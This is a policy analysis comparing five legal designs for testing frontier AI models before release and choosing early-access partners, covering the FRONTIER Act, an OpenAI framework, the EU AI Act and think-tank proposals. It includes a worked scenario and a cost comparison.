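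| Private verification with emergency orders | Computing power used in training, plus the developer's size | Licensed private auditor | None before release | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model | Only through an order that covers particular people | Hearing, then federal court |
| Published criteria for partners | Developer volunteers a model | Government-funded research centres | 30 days before partners get it | None | Government helps choose, using published criteria | Unspecified |

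### Testing by agreement

A developer gives a model to CAISI or Britain's AISI, which tests it and reports what it finds. The developer then decides how to respond. This design needs no new law, and the testers have no reason to look at a customer's application.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but didn't make the tests public or cover every frontier developer. CAISI has since added three companies, but any of the five can leave. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the country would never accept this arrangement in other industries with similar dangers. He puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million (the Associated Press puts it at $10 million) and thinks it needs at least $100 million.

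An agreement with the testers also doesn't restrain other officials. According to Sexton, the jailbreak report that led to the June export controls on Fable 5 went to officials who had taken no part in testing the model. Commerce imposed the controls even though its own testing centre had an agreement with Anthropic.

### A mandatory test without a veto

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines a framework that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the executive order. Under the framework, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

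The Institute for Security and Technology objects that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the legal deadline, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most models to test. If CAISI could finish 15 evaluations a year on time and developers submitted 20 models, five would be released without a finished test, and those five might be the most dangerous. The institute proposes either funding CAISI to keep up or giving it a limited extension.

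This design suits OpenAI, which would keep control of its release dates. The institute accepts the value of not putting a government censor between a company and its users. But it doubts that publicity and lawsuits are enough for the worst risks, because a company could still release a model after a published warning, and suing it afterward wouldn't undo a disaster.

The test doesn't affect who the customers are. OpenAI also wants developers to be free to share a model with outside evaluators and testing partners before or during the CAISI review. A developer could probably begin a limited early-access programme that way, which would help defenders but give them the model before its evaluation was finished.

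OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. The institute warns that if Congress did this first, the state rules would disappear years before CAISI had the methods to replace them.

### A test that can block release

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model above its computing threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but they don't need its permission to release a model.

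The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the Commission's decision in court.

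Like the FAA's power to ground an aircraft, this power is most useful once a model is on the market. The Act gives the Commission no role in choosing first customers. But if a developer responded to a request by limiting its model to vetted organisations, someone would have to decide which ones qualified.

Sexton wants the United States to act earlier, through a mandatory review of every frontier model. A model that failed could not be released to the public. He writes that he isn't trying to give the government a standing veto, since it already has one in practice. But blocking failed models requires someone to hold a veto, whether CAISI or a licensed auditor.

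He also wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get models before everyone else, which reintroduces customer selection. The memo doesn't specify who would decide which defenders to trust. Congress could list categories in the law, such as every hospital with an emergency department, and developers could apply the list themselves. If Congress left the choice to CAISI, one agency could both block a model and pick its first customers. That combination would be stronger than the one in the June order, which is voluntary.

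Sexton describes two drawbacks of giving CAISI this power. Developers release new models every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years to act. A future White House could also use the power for reasons other than safety.

Anthropic has proposed a similar system. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that on 10 June, two days before the Commerce letter, the company called for FAA-style testing in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed.

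### Private verification and an emergency order

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would rely on private auditors, called independent verification organisations, that the government licenses to check developers' safety claims.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that would grow with a developer's size. All developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Only developers with $10 billion in spending and revenue above $5 billion would need a licensed verification organisation.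 The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the audit for the middle group would check only whether a company followed its own framework. The licensed organisation would judge whether the largest companies' safety practices were good enough.

Neither kind of auditor would have to approve a model before release. Sexton criticises the bill for never requiring anyone to decide whether a model should be blocked. But the Commerce Secretary could stop a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. These include cyberattacks and help with making weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

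1. A verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
3. A provisional order can stop or limit use of the model for up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
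4. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Under the bill, an order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so it could let some customers keep a model that others had to give up. But the Secretary would have to lift any part of the order no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, the Secretary approved about 100 American institutions and left foreign security teams without access. To keep those teams out under the bill, he would need evidence that restoring their access would create such a risk.

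The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would close off much, though perhaps not all, of the route Commerce used in June. The Secretary's June letter was about military intelligence users abroad, and a future Secretary could argue that this was a different reason, so export controls were still available. The bill also wouldn't clearly stop officials from clearing trusted partners if they said the purpose was to strengthen infrastructure. It would therefore restrict one way of choosing customers but may leave the June framework in place.

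Sexton worries that auditors will approve models without real scrutiny because the companies they check also pay them. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules, and an auditor can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unsafe. But the bill also protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless the victim proves wilful misconduct that led to death or serious physical injury.

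Someone would also have to license the auditors. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for introducing the responsible official, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in its list of definitions. None of the bill's nine sections deals mainly with setting up or funding the office, which would have 180 days to write three sets of rules.

#### Where the bills stand

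The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. Like the later bill, the draft proposed independent verification organisations, but it also covered research funding, school curricula and workforce programmes. Sexton reports that it would have given CAISI at least $100 million a year. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that it would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no time limit, but it overrides state law only on frontier safety disclosure, audits and incident reports.

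*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

The sponsors have since begun rewriting the bill. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a version that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text wasn't public ten days later, so other parts may have changed too. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

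Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that voters want action on AI but that it is unclear what form that action will take.

### Published criteria for partners

A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would keep most of the June order but change who runs the model tests and how an organisation qualifies for early access. The government would still test models for up to 30 days and help choose trusted partners.

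The memo objects that the NSA both helps to set the benchmark and applies it, and that no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do the testing instead. A centre would test the model in a secure environment and report the result as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA director would still make the designation, but would have the centre's report to consider.

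Government sponsors fund these centres under contracts that restrict outside work, so developers can't win a favourable result by offering the centres business. But the Department of War, which sponsors the centres in the memo, also buys frontier models, so the centres are less independent of the government than of the developers.

NIST would write the partner criteria after a period of public comment. The memo suggests that an organisation should:

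- do important work in a critical infrastructure sector and have a specific use for the model
- be able to protect its access from intruders
- provide a security benefit that matches the commercial advantage it gains
- oversee and log its use of the model

A business relationship with the developer wouldn't disqualify an applicant, but it couldn't be the reason for choosing that applicant. The government would also recheck partners from time to time.

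The memo's precedent is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership that CISA set up in 2021 without publishing clear rules for membership. Its first members came mostly from the biggest cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee later told it to clarify how others could join.

Clearer criteria would help, but the memo's criterion on commercial advantage is hard to apply. Two officials could easily disagree about whether a bank's gain matched the public benefit of making the bank more secure. The memo also doesn't specify who would judge the applications, what happens if too many organisations qualify, or how a rejected applicant could appeal.

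The testing would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The memo projects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. At that rate, each evaluation would cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million in later years. Writing the partner criteria would cost $2.5 million, and maintaining them would cost less than $1 million a year. These are rough planning figures, and the Pentagon would need to make a proper estimate, according to the memo.

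### One model under five designs

Suppose a developer finishes a hosted model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gives it to the testers on day 0. By day 30, the testers have found that a skilled attacker can get past its safeguards, and the developer needs until day 90 to fix them.

The developer plans to give its partners the model on day 30 and everyone else on day 60, and it won't wait for the repair unless someone forces it to. Its partner list includes a large German bank that already spends a lot on its products, but not a small American hospital or the 12-person security firm that guards the hospital's network.

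Some results depend on further assumptions:

- **European Commission:** it requests a restriction on day 75, and the developer cuts off European users until the repair is ready.
- **Third Way:** the law counts both the hospital and the firm as defenders of critical infrastructure. It doesn't count foreign banks.
- **Emergency order:** the Commerce Secretary halts all outside use on day 40 and makes the order final before it lapses on day 85.
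- **Published criteria:** the small firm qualifies. The hospital doesn't, because it can't protect its account well enough.

| Design | Hospital | Small security firm | German bank | Public | Are the safeguards fixed when the public gets it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by agreement | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 30 | Day 60 | No |
| Mandatory test without a veto | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 30 | Day 60 | No, but the finding is public |
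| EU powers | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 30, with no access from day 75 to day 90 | Day 60, with the same gap for Europeans | No |
| Third Way's review | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Yes |
| Private verification, no order | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 30 | Day 60 | No |
| Private verification, emergency order | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30, with no access from day 40 to day 90 | Day 90 | Yes |
| Published criteria | Day 60, but its security firm can use the model from day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 if foreign partners can qualify, otherwise day 60 | Day 60 | No |

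Testing by agreement, the mandatory test and private verification without an order all produce the same dates, because the developer decides when to release and whom to admit. Only Third Way's review and the published criteria give the small American defenders access before the public. A published rule can also help a hospital that doesn't itself qualify, as long as someone competent who works for it does, such as the security firm.

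Only a power to block release guarantees that the public gets the repaired model. In the earlier misuse example, a public release had 1,000 hostile users, each of whom would carry out an average of half an extra break-in a year with the model's full help. If one in five got past the faulty safeguards, releasing the model 30 days before the repair would lead to about eight extra break-ins. Delaying release until the repair would avoid these break-ins but make every defender without early access wait another month.

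The example assumes that the developer refuses to wait for the repair. A developer that waited would release the model to the public on day 90 under every design. If the tests had found strong safeguards, no one would have had a reason to block the model, and the public could have had it on day 60 under every design. The power to block therefore matters mainly when a test finds a serious weakness and the developer won't delay release to fix it.

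### How the designs compare

| Design | Speed | Defenders' head start | Room for favouritism | Use of classified evidence | Cost to small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by agreement | No compulsory wait | Only if the developer offers one | Little for the testers, but other officials can still apply pressure | Possible in classified settings | Low |
| Mandatory test without a veto | A wait up to the legal deadline | Only if the developer offers one | Little for the testers | Possible once CAISI has the clearances and secure computers | Moderate |
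| Test that can block release | No wait in the EU, but possibly a long one under Third Way's plan | Built into Third Way's plan, absent in the EU | High if the tester also chooses the defenders | Easier for CAISI than for a private auditor | High if a small firm has to wait months for approval |
| Private verification with emergency orders | No routine wait, but an order can last months | Only if the developer offers one, or an order leaves defenders with access | Moderate. One official decides but has to give reasons. | Difficult | Low below the spending thresholds |
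| Published criteria for partners | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Yes | Moderate, because broad criteria leave discretion | Strong, because the research centres already do classified work | Low, because the government pays for the tests |

Classified evidence is a particular problem for private verification. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to show the developer, in a hearing, all the information behind a provisional order, with no exception for classified information. Full disclosure protects a developer against a false accusation. But if an intelligence agency learned that a foreign service was misusing a model, the Secretary might have to choose between exposing the source and leaving the evidence out.

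De Mooy suggests that officials could keep their benchmarks classified but publish a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether their models will face review.

The burden on small developers depends mostly on where the threshold is set. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes a supporter who says the bill's spending thresholds will let smaller companies build technology instead of dealing with red tape. OpenAI also promises to protect start-ups in its framework, but the Institute for Security and Technology argues that the framework's evaluations and audits could act as a tollbooth for a company just reaching the frontier. The framework doesn't define the threshold or specify who pays.

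A threshold that spares small developers can also exempt dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If the computing needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 0.5 × 10^26 in two years, and the bill would no longer cover it, even for emergency orders. The June order avoids this problem because it relies on tests of what a model can do.

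### Safeguards that fit several designs

#### Written reasons

The FRONTIER Act would require each order to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. If the developer could fix the problem, the order would have to explain how. The same rule could apply to early access, so that an organisation turned down for partner status would learn who refused it and which criterion it failed. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that approvals for drugs, vehicles and building projects all leave some record that courts or journalists can eventually examine.

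#### Time limits

A deadline's effect depends on what happens when officials miss it. OpenAI's framework would allow the release to go ahead, which protects developers from slow officials but gives them a reason to submit a model when CAISI is overloaded. A rule that blocked the release would give officials a reason to delay. Allowing one short extension, with published reasons, would reduce both problems. The partner stage also needs a time limit, since the June order sets none.

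#### Judicial review

Court review can come too late to help. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer generally couldn't go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, unless it claimed that the law was unconstitutional. A provisional order as short as the 18-day June controls could begin and end before a judge reviewed it, and perhaps before the Secretary had ruled on a request for a hearing. Letting developers go to court earlier would help, but a judge might then suspend an order while the danger was still real.

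The bill also gives these rights only to developers. If an order cut off a hospital's access to a model, the hospital would have to rely on the developer to challenge the order.

#### Logs of official contacts

Officials could keep calling developers about customers even if the government gave up its formal role, and none of the five designs requires them to record those calls. A Federal Communications Commission rule could serve as a model. It requires people who meet privately with the commission's officials about a pending decision to file a summary for the public record in many cases, usually within two business days.

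Officials and developers could both log each contact between them, so that an inspector could compare the two records. Parts of the logs might have to stay secret, since they could reveal partners' names or details of an unpatched flaw. The logs also wouldn't show whether a developer had guessed what officials wanted.

#### Open application

Any organisation could apply for partner status through a public form and get a dated answer. This would help volunteer maintainers and rural hospitals with no contacts at an AI company or in Washington. Developers could run the process themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for parts of their programmes, or the government could run it under the Federation of American Scientists' criteria.

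If each application took one working day to check, 2,000 of them would occupy about nine people for a year. The memo's estimate of under $1 million a year covers monitoring and revising the criteria, so checking applicants against them would cost extra.
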